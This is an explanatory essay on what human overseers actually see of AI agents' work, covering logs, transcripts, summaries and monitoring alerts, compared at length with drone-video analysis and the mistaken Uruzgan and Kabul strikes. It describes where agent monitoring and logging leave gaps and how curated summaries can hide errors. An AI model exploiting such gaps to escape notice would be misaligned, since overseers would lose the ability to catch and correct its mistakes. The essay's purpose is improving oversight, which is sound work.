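# Overseeing AI agents through narrow and curated views of what they do

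## What does an overseer see of an agent's work?

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions with tools, such as browsing the web, running code, editing files or sending messages. An overseer has to judge whether the work is acceptable and step in if it isn't. The overseer is usually a person, but sometimes another AI model acting for a person. Overseers rarely watch the work itself. They see a list of steps, a summary, a test result or a question from the system, which together make up the overseer's view. Military analysts have done a similar job for two decades, judging from drone video what strangers on the ground are doing. Investigators have closely examined some of their errors, including those behind the mistaken strikes in Uruzgan in 2010 and Kabul in 2021.

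The gap between what agents do and what overseers see is growing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains a common measure of what models can do, which is the length of task they complete about half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person would need. By late 2026, the best public models score well above a full working day on this measure. Agents also start other agents and work in teams, and nobody can read everything such a team does. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that overseeing it in real time may be infeasible.

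### From the changed world to an alert

Suppose a theatre asks an agent to merge duplicate entries in its list of 6,000 subscribers, correct addresses from recent emails, and send the clean list to the printer that mails the season brochure. The agent works for two hours and makes one bad mistake. It merges the entries of a mother and daughter who are both listed as "J. Martin" at the same address, and the daughter's paid subscription disappears. Here are the views the manager could have of the agent's work, from widest to narrowest.

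- The changed state of the world: the database as it now stands, the sent emails, the file on the printer's computer. The missing subscription is there for anyone who knows to look. The history is gone, though, unless someone kept a backup, and whatever the agent merely read has left no mark. Access rights decide how much of this the manager can inspect (the printer's computer is probably out of reach).
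- The full log, a record of events that software writes automatically as they happen. This brings back the order of events, but the software's maker and the customer's administrator decide how much content comes with it. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the guide to logging for its office agent Cowork, describes a default of metadata only: which tool ran, whether it succeeded, how long it took, how many bytes came back. An administrator can switch on the text of prompts and tool inputs, and the software still cuts long strings at 512 characters. For the coding agent Claude Code, Anthropic offers a setting that records tool outputs, but a call that ends in an error leaves no output record even then. On Cowork's default settings the manager would find a successful edit and neither Martin.
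- The transcript, meaning the full text of what the agent said and received. Both Martins appear here, because the agent had to read their entries. Events that never passed through the agent's text drop out, such as what the printer did with the file. The company running the agent decides who gets the transcript. As Chan, in *Visibility into AI Agents*, points out, such companies tend to have access to all of an agent's inputs and outputs, while a user may know little of what the agent is doing.
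- The trace, the account of steps, reasons and screenshots that the agent's interface shows to its user. Product designers decide what goes in. The reasons are often second-hand: according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting gives developers a Claude model's raw reasoning. A different model writes a summary of it, and the newest models leave out even the summary unless the developer asks for it.
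- A summary of steps, such as "merged 214 duplicates, updated 380 addresses, sent list to printer". A model has decided which steps deserve a mention. *HANSEL* (2026), a study of how people check web agents after the fact, notes that users can verify such a summary only by going back to what the agent actually did.
- The final report: "Your list is clean and the printer has it." The agent writes this one itself. The steps are gone, along with any hint in the reasoning that the Martin merge was a guess.
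- An alert, which delivers one suspicious event or, far more often, nothing. A fixed rule or a monitoring model decides. OpenAI has a model read its internal coding agents' sessions after they end and send suspicious cases to people, as IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes. Merging entries is exactly what the theatre asked for, so probably no alert would fire. The manager can't tell that silence from the silence of a job done well.

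Products differ a lot in where they leave their users on this ladder. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, went through the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. Ten gave detailed traces of actions with visible reasoning. Six showed summarised reasoning without detailed records of tool use, and twelve offered no usage monitoring at all or only a notice when the user hit a usage limit. (They did not test the products, so an undocumented feature could have escaped them.)

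Seeing more of an agent's work doesn't always help an overseer. *HANSEL* gives the example of a shopping task, where a complete trace can fill up with clicks, scrolls and failed searches that contribute nothing to the answer. A one-line summary such as "merged nine pairs with different birth dates" would help the theatre more than the whole transcript. Privacy is another reason to record less, because an agent's log reveals a lot about its user. Chan suggests that it may sometimes be enough to know that an agent used a certain tool, without the exact inputs and outputs.

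### Three faults of a view

The simplest fault a view can have is that it is narrow, meaning it covers too little. If the manager picks 20 of the 6,000 original entries at random and traces what became of them, the chance that the daughter's entry is among them is one in 300.

A view can also show the right event but leave out the context needed to understand it. "Merged record 4417 into record 4416" is accurate and complete, but only someone who knows that two subscribers share an address will see the mistake. Information about authority can also be missing. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) surveyed 63 public artifacts about agents, including papers, benchmarks and engineering notes, and found that 40 clearly described the agent's use of tools and 37 clearly described its monitoring or traces. But knowing that an agent called an outside service doesn't show who authorised the call or whether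 anyone independently checked the result.

An overseer's view can also be curated, meaning that someone or something has chosen, cut, ordered or worded the content before it reaches the overseer. All summaries are curated, and that is only a problem when the curation favours one reading. For example, "Merged 214 duplicates" describes all 214 pairs as duplicates, when the manager is supposed to judge whether they were.

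Thin coverage, missing context and a slanted summary need different fixes, though the manager may see the same tidy screen in all three cases. Checking more entries helps with thin coverage. It does little for missing context, since another thousand lines of "merged record X into record Y" won't show who lives where. A longer summary from the same model may just repeat the slant.

### How people watch drone video

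The US Air Force's Predator and Reaper drones send back full-motion video, a live and usually detailed stream that covers a small area. In *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation* (2012), RAND, a research institute that advises the Air Force, reports that crews compare using the camera to looking through a soda straw. The camera covers tens or hundreds of square metres at 30 frames a second. A wide-area sensor called Gorgon Stare covered several square kilometres at two frames a second.

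The crew has three members, according to Air Combat Command's *MICs provide vital support to Predator, Reaper mission*. The pilot flies the aircraft from a ground station that may be on the other side of the world. The sensor operator steers the camera. The mission intelligence coordinator exchanges information with ground forces, command centres and intelligence organisations, much of it by text chat, and keeps the other two informed.

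Screeners are analysts who watch the same video from yet another location and report by text message what it shows. RAND found that a screening team typically had three or four people: at least one who watched the screen constantly, one who handled communication, and a supervisor. Truthout's *How Private Sector Is Cashing in on Pentagon's "Insatiable Demand"* describes an analyst in Florida who had to type anything suspicious into a chat channel that the drone's pilots could see. He said an observation was hard to revise once it was in the chat.

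The commander of the troops on the ground, who is last in the chain, often acts on a description of the video rather than the video itself. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) reported that an Army captain ordered the Uruzgan strike partly on the basis of a distant analyst's reading of the video.

Messages can fail to reach the people who need them. In April 2011 a Predator missile killed two Americans in Afghanistan whom the crew had mistaken for insurgents, and the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* traces the messages sent before the strike. A screener in Indiana typed that the three figures were friendly, withdrew that a moment later, and wrote that he couldn't tell who they were. He remained certain that they were firing west, away from the Marines on the road. The coordinator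 in California and a trainee thought the shots went east. The trainee asked the screener to check again and did not pass his messages to the crew. The screener could not hear the radio traffic showing that a strike was imminent, and the pilot fired without knowing that anyone had doubts.

An agent's work reaches its user through a chain with much the same links.

| Link | Drone video | AI agent |
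|---|---|---|
| What is under watch | People on the ground | The agent and the systems it changes |
| What captures events | A camera that the sensor operator steers | A log that an administrator configures |
| What turns events into words | Screeners | A summarising or monitoring model |
| What passes the words on | The mission intelligence coordinator | The interface or alert queue |
| Who acts on them | The commander, through the pilot | The user |

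The comparison with drone surveillance is inexact in places. An agent usually writes its own final report, whereas the people a drone watches write none of the text that the commander reads. Screeners also work live and under time pressure, while a user can return to an agent's log later if the log kept the content.

The problem of volume carries over almost unchanged. RAND calculated the staff needed to screen the roughly 3,900 camera views that new sensors might supply by 2015. At the official rate of 30 analysts per view, which allows for shifts and leave, the total was 117,000 people, about a third of the active-duty Air Force. RAND called this a fictitious "scare number", but it showed that a person or program would have to choose what people looked at.

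### Seeing, understanding and being able to act

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, separate oversight from control. They use "control" to mean operational measures that people take before or during a system's work to prevent failures, such as a hard limit on an agent's spending. Oversight mostly happens afterwards or at the level of policy, and it aims to detect failures, repair them and give people reasons to prevent the next one. To prevent harm, oversight therefore needs some means of control. Gaube and colleagues instead define human oversight as monitoring plus intervening, which includes part of what Manheim and Homewood call control.

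On either definition, having a good view is a separate requirement from being able to act. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists both among four conditions for an effective overseer, as "epistemic access" and "causal power" (the other two are self-control and fitting intentions). In the April 2011 strike, the screener correctly identified the direction of fire but had no power to stop the missile. Analysts told investigators that they were trained not to intercede when US troops were in danger, unless they saw women and children or signs of a war crime. The Marines at the patrol base had the power to stop the missile but never got the screener's message. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop in 20 of 30 AI agents, but this does little for users who can't see when to use it.

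Researchers who study pilots and plant operators use the term *situation awareness* for what these people need to know about the situation they are in. The engineer Mica Endsley's standard definition has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. For the theatre's manager, perceiving means noticing that two Martin entries became one. Understanding means realising that they were two different people and that one has lost something she paid for. Projecting means seeing that the printer will mail her nothing and that there is still time to call.

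What the view includes limits how well an overseer can monitor an agent. According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the information is available and the overseer detects it and interprets it correctly. Training and good screen design can help with detection and interpretation, but neither can recover an entry that the log never stored. Manheim and Homewood note that auditing logs for past errors also works only if the audit can establish what happened.

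### Measuring oversight

The obvious measure of an overseer is the share of errors caught, or hit rate. On its own it rewards blanket suspicion, since an overseer who rejects everything catches every error. So it has to come with the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items that the overseer wrongly rejects. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a work on how to test people who use AI, combines the two with the standard formulas of signal detection theory:

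$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(FA)\right]$$

Here *H* is the hit rate, *FA* is the false-alarm rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve (0.5 becomes 0, and 0.84 becomes about 1). Sensitivity, *d′*, measures how well the overseer tells bad work from good. The criterion, *c*, measures which way the overseer leans, and is negative for someone quick to object. An overseer who catches 80% of errors with 20% false alarms has a *d′* of about 1.68 and a *c* of zero. One who catches 95% with 55% false alarms has a *d′* of about 1.52 and a *c* of about −0.89. The second overseer catches more errors because they object more readily, but they are slightly worse at telling bad work from good. Whether that lean is a mistake depends on the consequences of misses and false alarms. It is sensible if, for example, a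 miss is a disaster and a false alarm wastes a minute.

Experiments from the early 1970s on guards watching prison cameras, which RAND recounts, show why hits and false alarms both matter. Observers with a single screen caught every suspicious incident. With four or nine screens, they caught 83–84% and raised more false alarms. Because hits fell while false alarms rose, the observers were telling suspicious behaviour from ordinary behaviour less well. If both had fallen, the observers might only have become less willing to raise an alarm.

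Measures of oversight should also include the time it takes, because a manager who rechecks all 6,000 entries by hand will find the Martins but might as well not have used an agent. The remaining measure is whether an overseer's confidence matches their accuracy. About 90% of the judgements they make with 90% confidence should turn out right. Overseers can be badly overconfident when there are silent defects, which are errors that none of the signals shown to them reveals. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent, and they were often highly confident while missing such defects. False confidence is worse than uncertainty, because an overseer who feels sure has no reason to open the log.

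## What do experiments show about judging behaviour from video?

Video is convenient for studying how a view affects judgement, because researchers can show the same event to different people in different ways. If one group sees a foul at normal speed, another sees it in slow motion, and they disagree about whether the player meant it, the replay speed is the likely reason. The experiments are limited as evidence about drone crews because none of the participants were working military video analysts. Most were office staff, volunteers or online workers. The main exceptions were football officials in two of the studies and seven people with drone experience.

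### The soda-straw trade-off

A camera records a limited number of pixels in each frame, and its radio link carries a limited amount of data per second. Suppose a sensor has to cover a ground area *A* at *f* frames a second, with each pixel covering a square of ground of width *g*. It then has to deliver

$$\text{pixels per second} = \frac{A}{g^2} \times f$$

A high-definition frame has 1,920 by 1,080 pixels. If each pixel covers 5 cm of ground, the frame covers 96 by 54 metres, and a person's shoulders are about ten pixels wide. If the operator zooms out until the frame covers ten times the width and height, the shoulders shrink to about one pixel. Keeping the original detail over the larger area would take 100 times as many pixels. At the same data rate, a 30-frame-a-second camera could send only about one frame every three seconds.

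Designers therefore have to trade area against frame rate. Mobility Engineering's *Adding Context to Full-Motion Video for Improved Surveillance and Situational Awareness*, by two executives of the surveillance company AEVEX Aerospace, describes this trade-off. Ordinary drone video covers a small area, which produces the soda-straw view. Wide-area sensors record fewer frames per second, so they are poor at showing fast movement and human behaviour. At two frames a second, a car doing 50 km/h moves about seven metres between frames, and a person can drop something in that half-second. Wide-area recordings are therefore better for tracing where a car came from, but worse than soda-straw video for seeing what the driver does with their hands.

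Even a camera that passes over the right place may not show it well enough. Morse, Engh and Goodrich, in *UAV Video Coverage Quality Maps and Prioritized Indexing*, proposed a score for how well a drone's camera has seen each point on the ground. The score for a single frame, *S*, runs from 0 to 1 and falls with distance and with a slanting view. They treat it as a rough probability of spotting a target there, and combine the frames like this:

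$$S_{\text{total}} = 1 - \prod_j (1 - S_j)$$

Ten poor looks at 0.05 each combine to 0.40, less than one decent look at 0.5. The formula assumes that the looks are independent, but often they aren't. If a tree hides the missing hiker from the east, ten more frames from the east won't help, just as an overseer learns nothing new by rereading one summary ten times. A second version of the score therefore gives more weight to views from new directions.

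Eighteen volunteers tested the single-frame score by viewing 82 frames from a real search flight for two seconds each. Of these frames, 52 had a figure in a red shirt and jeans pasted into them. The score's correlation with the volunteers' performance was 0.56, so it accounted for roughly a third of the variation. Some volunteers said the background behind the figure often mattered more once the resolution was reasonable.

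*Camera-Equipped Mini UAVs for Wilderness Search Support* (Adams, Cooper and colleagues, 2007) explains that a viewer who must decide in real time needs enough glimpses of each spot, which slows the search. Finding every target therefore constantly conflicts with covering the most ground.

### Context helps people place things

One remedy for the soda-straw view is to show the video within its surroundings. Drury, Richer and colleagues tested this in 2006 with 12 people from a technology company, in *Comparing Situation Awareness for Two Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Human Interface Approaches*. None specialised in search and rescue, though two had some experience flying light aircraft or gliders.

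The participants watched video from a simulated drone searching for lost hunters in orange jackets and marked each hunter's position on a paper map. Everyone did the task twice, for about 13 minutes each time. In one run they saw only the video. In the other, the video appeared at the same size inside a computer model of the surrounding terrain, with the outline of the aircraft in front of it. The drone flew a fixed route, so everyone had the same chance to see each hunter. The researchers varied the order of the displays and the hunters' positions.

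With the video alone, the marks were off by 66 mm on average, on a map about 250 mm wide. With the terrain they were off by 54 mm, a statistically significant improvement (p < 0.05). But people missed almost as many hunters with the terrain as without it: 3.11 on average against 3.33, which was not a significant difference. (The individual results in the paper average 2.83 rather than 3.11, so there may be a misprint.)

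The extra context helped people know where things were but did not help them notice those things. This makes sense because the terrain came from stored data, which would not include a hunter who got lost that morning.

The way the researchers scored the maps makes both halves of that result less certain. People often declined to mark a hunter they had seen when they weren't sure of the position, so "missed" doesn't always mean "not noticed". The researchers also had to assign an error to unmarked hunters, and chose 125 mm, half the width of the map. One participant marked nobody with the plain video and so received 125 mm for every hunter. Without that person, the average improvement falls from about 12.5 mm to 10 mm, and a paired t-test on the rest gives a p-value of about 0.09. Four of the 12 participants did worse with the terrain. The benefit is plausible, but the evidence for it here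 is weak.

The participants strongly preferred the terrain display. They rated their knowledge of the drone's position relative to the hunters at 3.9 out of 7 with the terrain and 2.7 without it. Several also thought the video ran more slowly with the terrain display, although the speed was identical.

Matching an aerial view to a view from the ground is harder still. NC State's *Changes in Perspective May Affect How Useful Drones Really Are* describes an experiment in which 18 people saw two pictures of a virtual city, the second with an object missing, and had to show where the object had been. They did best when both pictures were aerial. When the first was aerial and the second was from the ground, their answers were four times as far from the right place and took at least a second longer. Someone on the ground who acts on a report from the air has to make the same switch, usually without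 seeing the aerial picture.

### Mosaics help people notice things

Another remedy for the narrow "soda straw" view is to keep recent frames on the screen for longer. Software can match each new frame to the last few seconds of video and stitch them into a mosaic, a larger picture that grows at one edge and fades at the other. Unlike stored terrain, a mosaic is made from real footage of the search area, so it can show the missing person.

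Stitching video frames into a mosaic gives the viewer much more time to spot an object. In an example from Lin, Roscheck and colleagues, in *Supporting Wilderness Search and Rescue with Integrated Intelligence*, an object that appeared in only a few frames of the original video stayed visible in the mosaic for nearly a hundred. At 30 frames a second, that is about three seconds instead of a fraction of a second. Morse, Gerhardt and colleagues (2008), in *Application and Evaluation of Spatiotemporal Enhancement of Live Aerial Video*, tested whether people make use of the extra time. Their participants detected objects better with mosaics than without them, and found the mosaics easier to use. Mosaics also outperformed video that software had stabilised to remove the shaking, so the benefit didn't come only from a steadier picture.

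Most of a mosaic is a few seconds old, and stitching works best on static scenes, so mosaics are better for finding someone lying injured than for watching a crowd. The quick stitching method also works best over fairly flat ground. Processing can reduce the frame rate too. BYU MAGICC Lab's *geo referenced mosaics* compares raw video at 30 frames a second with a mosaic that a laptop produced at 10.

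Software can also direct viewers' attention to parts of a video. In *Unusual-Object Detection in Color Video for Wilderness Search and Rescue*, Thornton (2010) overlaid markers wherever a detector found something unusual. Participants in a simulated search found more of the relevant objects, with no significant change in false detections, so the markers seem to have raised their sensitivity. But the markers also make the view a curated one. A detector for unusual colours will presumably help less in finding a hiker in a brown coat, and the markers may draw attention away from unmarked places.

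### Slow motion and intent

A screener has to find a person and also judge what the person is doing and why. Some features of a video can affect that judgement without hiding anything.

John Lewis pleaded guilty to murdering a police officer during a robbery. At his 2009 trial in Pennsylvania, the jury had to decide whether he had acted in panic or with premeditation, in an encounter that took about two seconds. *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent* (Converse, Caruso and Burns, 2016) reports four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a murder and broadcast replays of violent contact in American football. People who watched in slow motion could see an action as more intentional than those who watched at normal speed, partly because they felt the actor had had more time to act.

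The effect was hard to remove. Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* reports that people still felt the actor had more time even when they knew how much time had really passed. MindBlog's *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (2016) reproduces the researchers' summary of four further experiments, with 2,737 people, in which letting viewers see both speeds reduced the bias but did not eliminate it.

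According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Can slow-motion video bias jury trials?*, juries who saw the slow version in one experiment were nearly four times as likely to return a unanimous verdict of first-degree murder. The researchers simulated these juries from the answers of people who had judged the case alone. The fourfold difference between juries could come from a modest difference between jurors, because requiring unanimity magnifies small differences. If each of 12 independent jurors has an 80% chance of voting for first-degree murder, all 12 will do so about 7% of the time. At 90% each, it happens about 28% of the time.

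Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video*, didn't find the same bias in experts. They showed 80 elite English referees and assistant referees 60 incidents from foreign leagues, at normal or quarter speed. The officials judged 53.8% of incidents deliberate in slow motion and 56.3% at normal speed, a small, non-significant difference in the opposite direction. Slow motion did lead them to distinguish more sharply between offences that had earned a yellow card, which they rated as less severe, and those that had earned a red card, which they rated as more severe.

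Mather and Breivik criticise the earlier football experiment for relying on a single clip of one tackle and on online participants who weren't experts in the sport. In their own experiment, every clip lasted six seconds, so a slow clip covered only a second and a half of play, while a normal-speed clip also showed the build-up and the aftermath. This is realistic for video refereeing, but it doesn't separate the effect of speed from the effect of context.

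Another study of referees, *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, found that slow motion made them more likely to choose a heavier punishment. This gives the original finding some support, but Mather and Breivik point out that the study did not measure perceived intent directly and found no difference in the accuracy of decisions. Overall, slow motion seems able to bias untrained viewers of a violent act, while its effect on experts varies with the incident.

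Football's rule-makers already advise officials to use slow motion mainly for facts, such as where contact occurred, and normal speed for judging the intensity of an offence. Officials who follow this advice see both versions, and the slow one might still influence their judgement. Mather and Breivik also tested for this by reversing the order of the clips, and found no significant effect on judgements of intent.

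### Where the camera stands

Changing the camera's position can have a similar effect to changing the playback speed. Turner, Caruso and colleagues (2019), in *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera*, compared footage from a camera worn on the chest with footage of the same incident filmed from a short distance away, as a police car's dashboard camera would film it. The body camera shows what its wearer faces but little of the wearer. Across eight experiments, people who saw the body camera footage rated the wearer's actions as less intentional.

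The effect sizes in the table are Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. At a *d* of 0.4, a randomly chosen viewer of the dashboard version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen viewer of the other version about 61% of the time.

| Experiment | People | What they saw | Body camera, mean out of 7 | Dashboard camera, mean out of 7 | *d* |
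|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | Real police incidents | 5.10 | 5.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 105 | One man bumping into another | 2.66 | 3.25 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 220 | One woman bumping into another | 2.79 | 3.58 | 0.29 |
| 6 | 308 | Deliberate acts, such as tipping over a cup | 4.97 | 6.40 | 1.01 |
| 7 | 425 | The same deliberate acts | 5.42 | 6.61 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 203 | A real police incident, with a written report | 3.09 | 3.63 | 0.39 |

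(The averages and spreads for experiment 3 imply a *d* of about 0.49, so the published 0.29 looks like an error.)

Turner and colleagues found no support for one natural explanation of the gap, that viewers of body-camera footage put themselves in the wearer's place and make excuses for them. They tested this in experiments 4 and 5, with 348 and 260 people. Telling people to take the officer's perspective did not change the gap, and neither did telling them that an innocent person had been hurt.

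The researchers favour the simpler explanation that people attribute more intention to someone they can see. In experiments 6 and 7, the gap disappeared when the body-camera video showed the wearer's arms or feet. Adding the wearer's name and photograph didn't remove it, although the researchers had expected this to help. They suggest that movement matters more than identity, because moving arms show how the action unfolds.

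Nobody can say which group of viewers was right about the officer's intent in the real police footage. The cup-tipping videos are more informative because the actors acted on purpose. Viewers who couldn't see the actor's body rated the actor's intent at about 5 out of 7 on average, against about 6.5 for those who could, so the narrower view made them less accurate. A dashboard camera may not always be better, because a view that emphasises the actor could also make people see too much intention, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge.

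In experiment 8, people eligible for jury duty read a police report about a driver who crashed after an officer startled him. Some also watched one of the two videos. Of the body-camera viewers, 49% would have indicted the officer for assault, compared with 71% of dashboard-camera viewers and 73% of those who only read the report. Yet this last group gave the lowest ratings of intent, at 2.10. The researchers hadn't predicted this and could only speculate about the cause. The result suggests that a video affects a verdict in other ways besides changing the viewer's opinion of intent.

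The psychologist Daniel Lassiter and his colleagues studied the same kind of effect in filmed police interrogations. A confession tends to look more voluntary when the camera shows only the suspect than when it shows the suspect and the interrogator equally. The pressure comes from the interrogator, who is off camera in the first case. As Turner and colleagues note, such effects arise mainly while people watch, rather than when they later recall what they saw, so a warning after the video may come too late.

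A drone's camera, like a dashboard camera, keeps the watched person's body in view. If the effect that Turner and colleagues found carries over to drones, screeners would see more purpose in a person's movements than they would from the ground. The study did not test overhead footage, though, and a person a dozen pixels high may not stand out in the same way.

People may not take any of this into account. Converse told Scientific American that people often accept video as the absolute truth, even when someone has manipulated it.

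### When explanations get in the way

Giving people more information to make up for a narrow view can make them miss more, though it sometimes does no harm. Fenimore (2011), in *A Foveated System for Wilderness Search and Rescue in Manned Aircraft*, combined several video streams in one display of mixed resolution, and a user study suggested that people searched as well as before. But the guards in the prison-camera experiments missed more incidents when they had more screens, and written explanations can compete for attention as extra screens do.

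*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) studied people who supervised four search drones at once. The drones made their own decisions, such as flying lower in mist or following a person they had detected, and the screen explained each decision. The participants were 78 online workers without drone expertise and seven people with one to five years of experience as drone pilots, developers or researchers. Each online worker watched one of five recorded missions, which lasted about 90 seconds, and the experienced group watched all five.

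When only one thing happened, and the drone responded correctly, everyone understood it. Three missions had two events at almost the same time, and Agrawal and Cleland-Huang compared two of these missions to see how the amount of explanation affected understanding. In one, the display gave only a short label beside each drone, such as the event and the drone's response, and 64% of the online workers understood both events. In the other, a box added details of the reasoning, the changes to the flight and pictures from the video, and only 48% understood both. The most common complaint was that things happened too fast.

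We would expect overload to produce a gap in this direction, but the gap is weak evidence because, with 78 people spread over five missions, 16 percentage points amount to only a few people. The complaints about speed and clutter are also evidence of overload, as is an earlier trial of the display, in which 83% of the students couldn't understand or check all the simultaneous events.

The explanations also presented mistakes as facts. In one mission, a drone mistook an object on the ground for a person and began to follow it. Five of the seven experienced participants accepted that a person was there. The online workers answered only 23% of the questions about that mission correctly, compared with 62.5% for a mission in which a drone correctly reported mist. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people trust the drones too much. Their results show that people often believed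 false explanations, but can't show that people would have done better without an explanation, because every mission included one.

The online workers could have found the errors by watching the video, which was on screen throughout. More than 80% looked at the drone's video, or said they wanted to, when they had a single event to check. When there were two events and a drone had got one wrong, only about 20% reported looking at the video from both drones. Some looked at the still pictures in the explanation box instead.

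## Why did drone crews and analysts misread what they watched?

The crews and analysts behind the Uruzgan and Kabul strikes mistook civilians for fighters even though they were professionals who watched for hours. Most people in the video experiments were amateurs who watched for seconds or minutes.

Far more is public about Uruzgan than about Kabul. Major General Timothy McHale led the US command's investigation of Uruzgan, and Brigadier General Robert Otto of the Air Force then investigated the drone crew separately. Freedom-of-information requests led to the release of McHale's file, with over 2,000 pages of appendices, and a transcript of the crew's conversations, which Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published as *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. The main report on Kabul, by Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, is classified, but the public has his briefing,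 a short fact sheet and a redacted copy of an earlier investigation.

### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

At about 3 a.m., a US Special Forces team landed near the village of Khod with 30 Afghan soldiers and police to look for a Taliban explosives factory. Holder's *The centrality of militarised drone operators in militarised drone operations* reports that they found the village deserted and heard intercepted radio calls telling insurgents to prepare an attack. A gunship overhead spotted vehicles driving south towards the team, and a Predator drone crew in Nevada began watching the vehicles too. When the gunship ran low on fuel and left at about 5:35, the drone's camera became the team's only view of the vehicles.

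The passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban had persecuted. They were driving to Kandahar through Taliban territory, together and in the dark, because they thought that was safer, but this precaution made them look suspicious. The geographer Derek Gregory reconstructs the morning from McHale's file in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. In his account, the Afghan soldiers told the Americans that nobody came down from there at night with lights on, and that the vehicles were bringing reinforcements.

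The captain in command on the ground got his account of the video through a chain of people. Screeners in Florida typed messages to the crew's intelligence coordinator, who read them aloud. The pilot chose what to radio to the air controller, the member of the ground team who directs aircraft, and the controller told the captain. The descriptions changed on the way:

| Time | What the screeners wrote | What the crew said among themselves | What the pilot told the ground team |
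|---|---|---|---|
| 5:34 | One man has a "possible weapon" | The pilot and camera operator think they see a rifle | One man has a "possible rifle" |
| 5:36–5:38 | One child, then two, near an SUV | The camera operator doubts it, and the coordinator has seen no children | "Two possible children" |
| 5:40–5:41 | A man helps a child into the SUV | Men are wrestling in the pickup | "Potential use of human shields" |
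| 7:08–7:10 | The vehicles are leaving, and are too far away to be flanking | They may be flanking, too soon to tell | The crew can't tell; nothing about the screeners' view |
| After 7:30 | 21 men, no women, two possible children; later one adolescent | The children look about 12 | "Early teens", then "only one adolescent" |

The pilot complained that the screeners were quick to report children and slow to report rifles, and he asked why they hadn't written "possible child". He later told McHale that he added "possible" whenever the crew was unsure of a screener's call. That rule is sensible for a single message, but here it weakened the observation that gave the captain most reason to hold fire. A senior intelligence NCO maintained that every call had been only "possible", but the messages he read into McHale's record had no such qualifier on the children. The screeners also contributed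 to the later downgrade. The camera operator put the children's age at about 12 without consulting the screeners, but they then agreed, and afterwards revised their count to one adolescent.

At about 6:15 the passengers got out for the dawn prayer, and one of the crew remarked that praying was what the Taliban do. (Geographical Imaginations attributes the remark to the camera operator, Holder to the pilot.) Shortly before 7, two fighter jets flew over and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The air controller wondered whether they were avoiding contact or flanking his team (circling to attack from the side). The lead screener, following the route on a digital map, wrote twice that it didn't look like flanking. The coordinator later suggested to the crew that the vehicles might have given up, but didn't mention that the screeners thought so. The coordinator dropped the idea when the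 pilot thought the road was bending south.

Officers in the operations centre at Kandahar were watching the same video. Captain Brad Cowan, their military lawyer, asked how far the vehicles were from the team and was told 12.8 km. He saw nothing in the video that indicated a hostile act or hostile intent, and the likely presence of children made him hesitate. The staff agreed to have helicopters stop the vehicles so that troops could search them.

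The captain at Khod knew nothing about this plan. Intercepted messages about fighters gathering and reports of women and children leaving nearby villages led him to conclude that the Taliban were surrounding him. He later said he had told Kandahar he was about to strike. McHale's team couldn't check this because its records of his reports stopped at 6:50.

At 8:46 two helicopters destroyed all three vehicles, which were then 15 km from Khod according to one of McHale's investigators and 21 km according to Holder. Observers reported women near the wreckage within six minutes and children within 25. The crew had counted three rifles during the morning, and the screeners had agreed, but nobody found any weapons.

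The number of dead is still uncertain. According to Holder, the investigations put it at up to 16. But U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) gives up to 23 dead and 12 injured, and Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* notes that the Army made 23 compensation payments to families of the dead.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

On 26 August 2021, during the evacuation of Kabul, an attack at the airport killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans. Three days later, a US drone killed an aid worker and nine other civilians. General Kenneth McKenzie, who led U.S. Central Command, explained the strike in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, the strike cell (the team that tracked and attacked targets) and leaders at the airport had received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats.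 Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla. Analysts had also linked a compound to the Islamic State's Afghan branch, and as many as six Reaper drones were watching it.

At 8:52 a.m. a white Corolla pulled up there. Two men got out, took a bag from a third man and drove away. The drones followed the car for the next eight hours. It picked up another man with a bag and stopped at a compound that included the office of Nutrition and Education International, an aid organisation, where the men unloaded bags and jugs. At about that time, a sensitive source indicated that an Islamic State cell leader was dropping off supplies in Kabul. In the afternoon several men loaded the boot again.

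The car's driver was Zemerai Ahmadi, who had worked for the aid organisation for 15 years. He dropped off his passengers and, at 4:51 p.m., backed into the courtyard of his family home, about 3 km from the airport. The missile struck two minutes later.

The strike cell mistook the car's load that afternoon for explosives, and mistook a man who walked up to the car in the courtyard for a co-conspirator. It reported to commanders that there were two adult men, one in the car and one outside. The strike killed ten people, seven of them children. Said told reporters that a child was visible in the video two minutes before the launch but was "100% not obvious", and that an observer would have had to be looking for it (Stars and Stripes, 2021).

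A fireball followed the strike, and the cell reported a secondary explosion, which seemed to prove that the car had carried a bomb. Later analysis found that a propane tank behind the car was the most likely cause.

### What they expected to see

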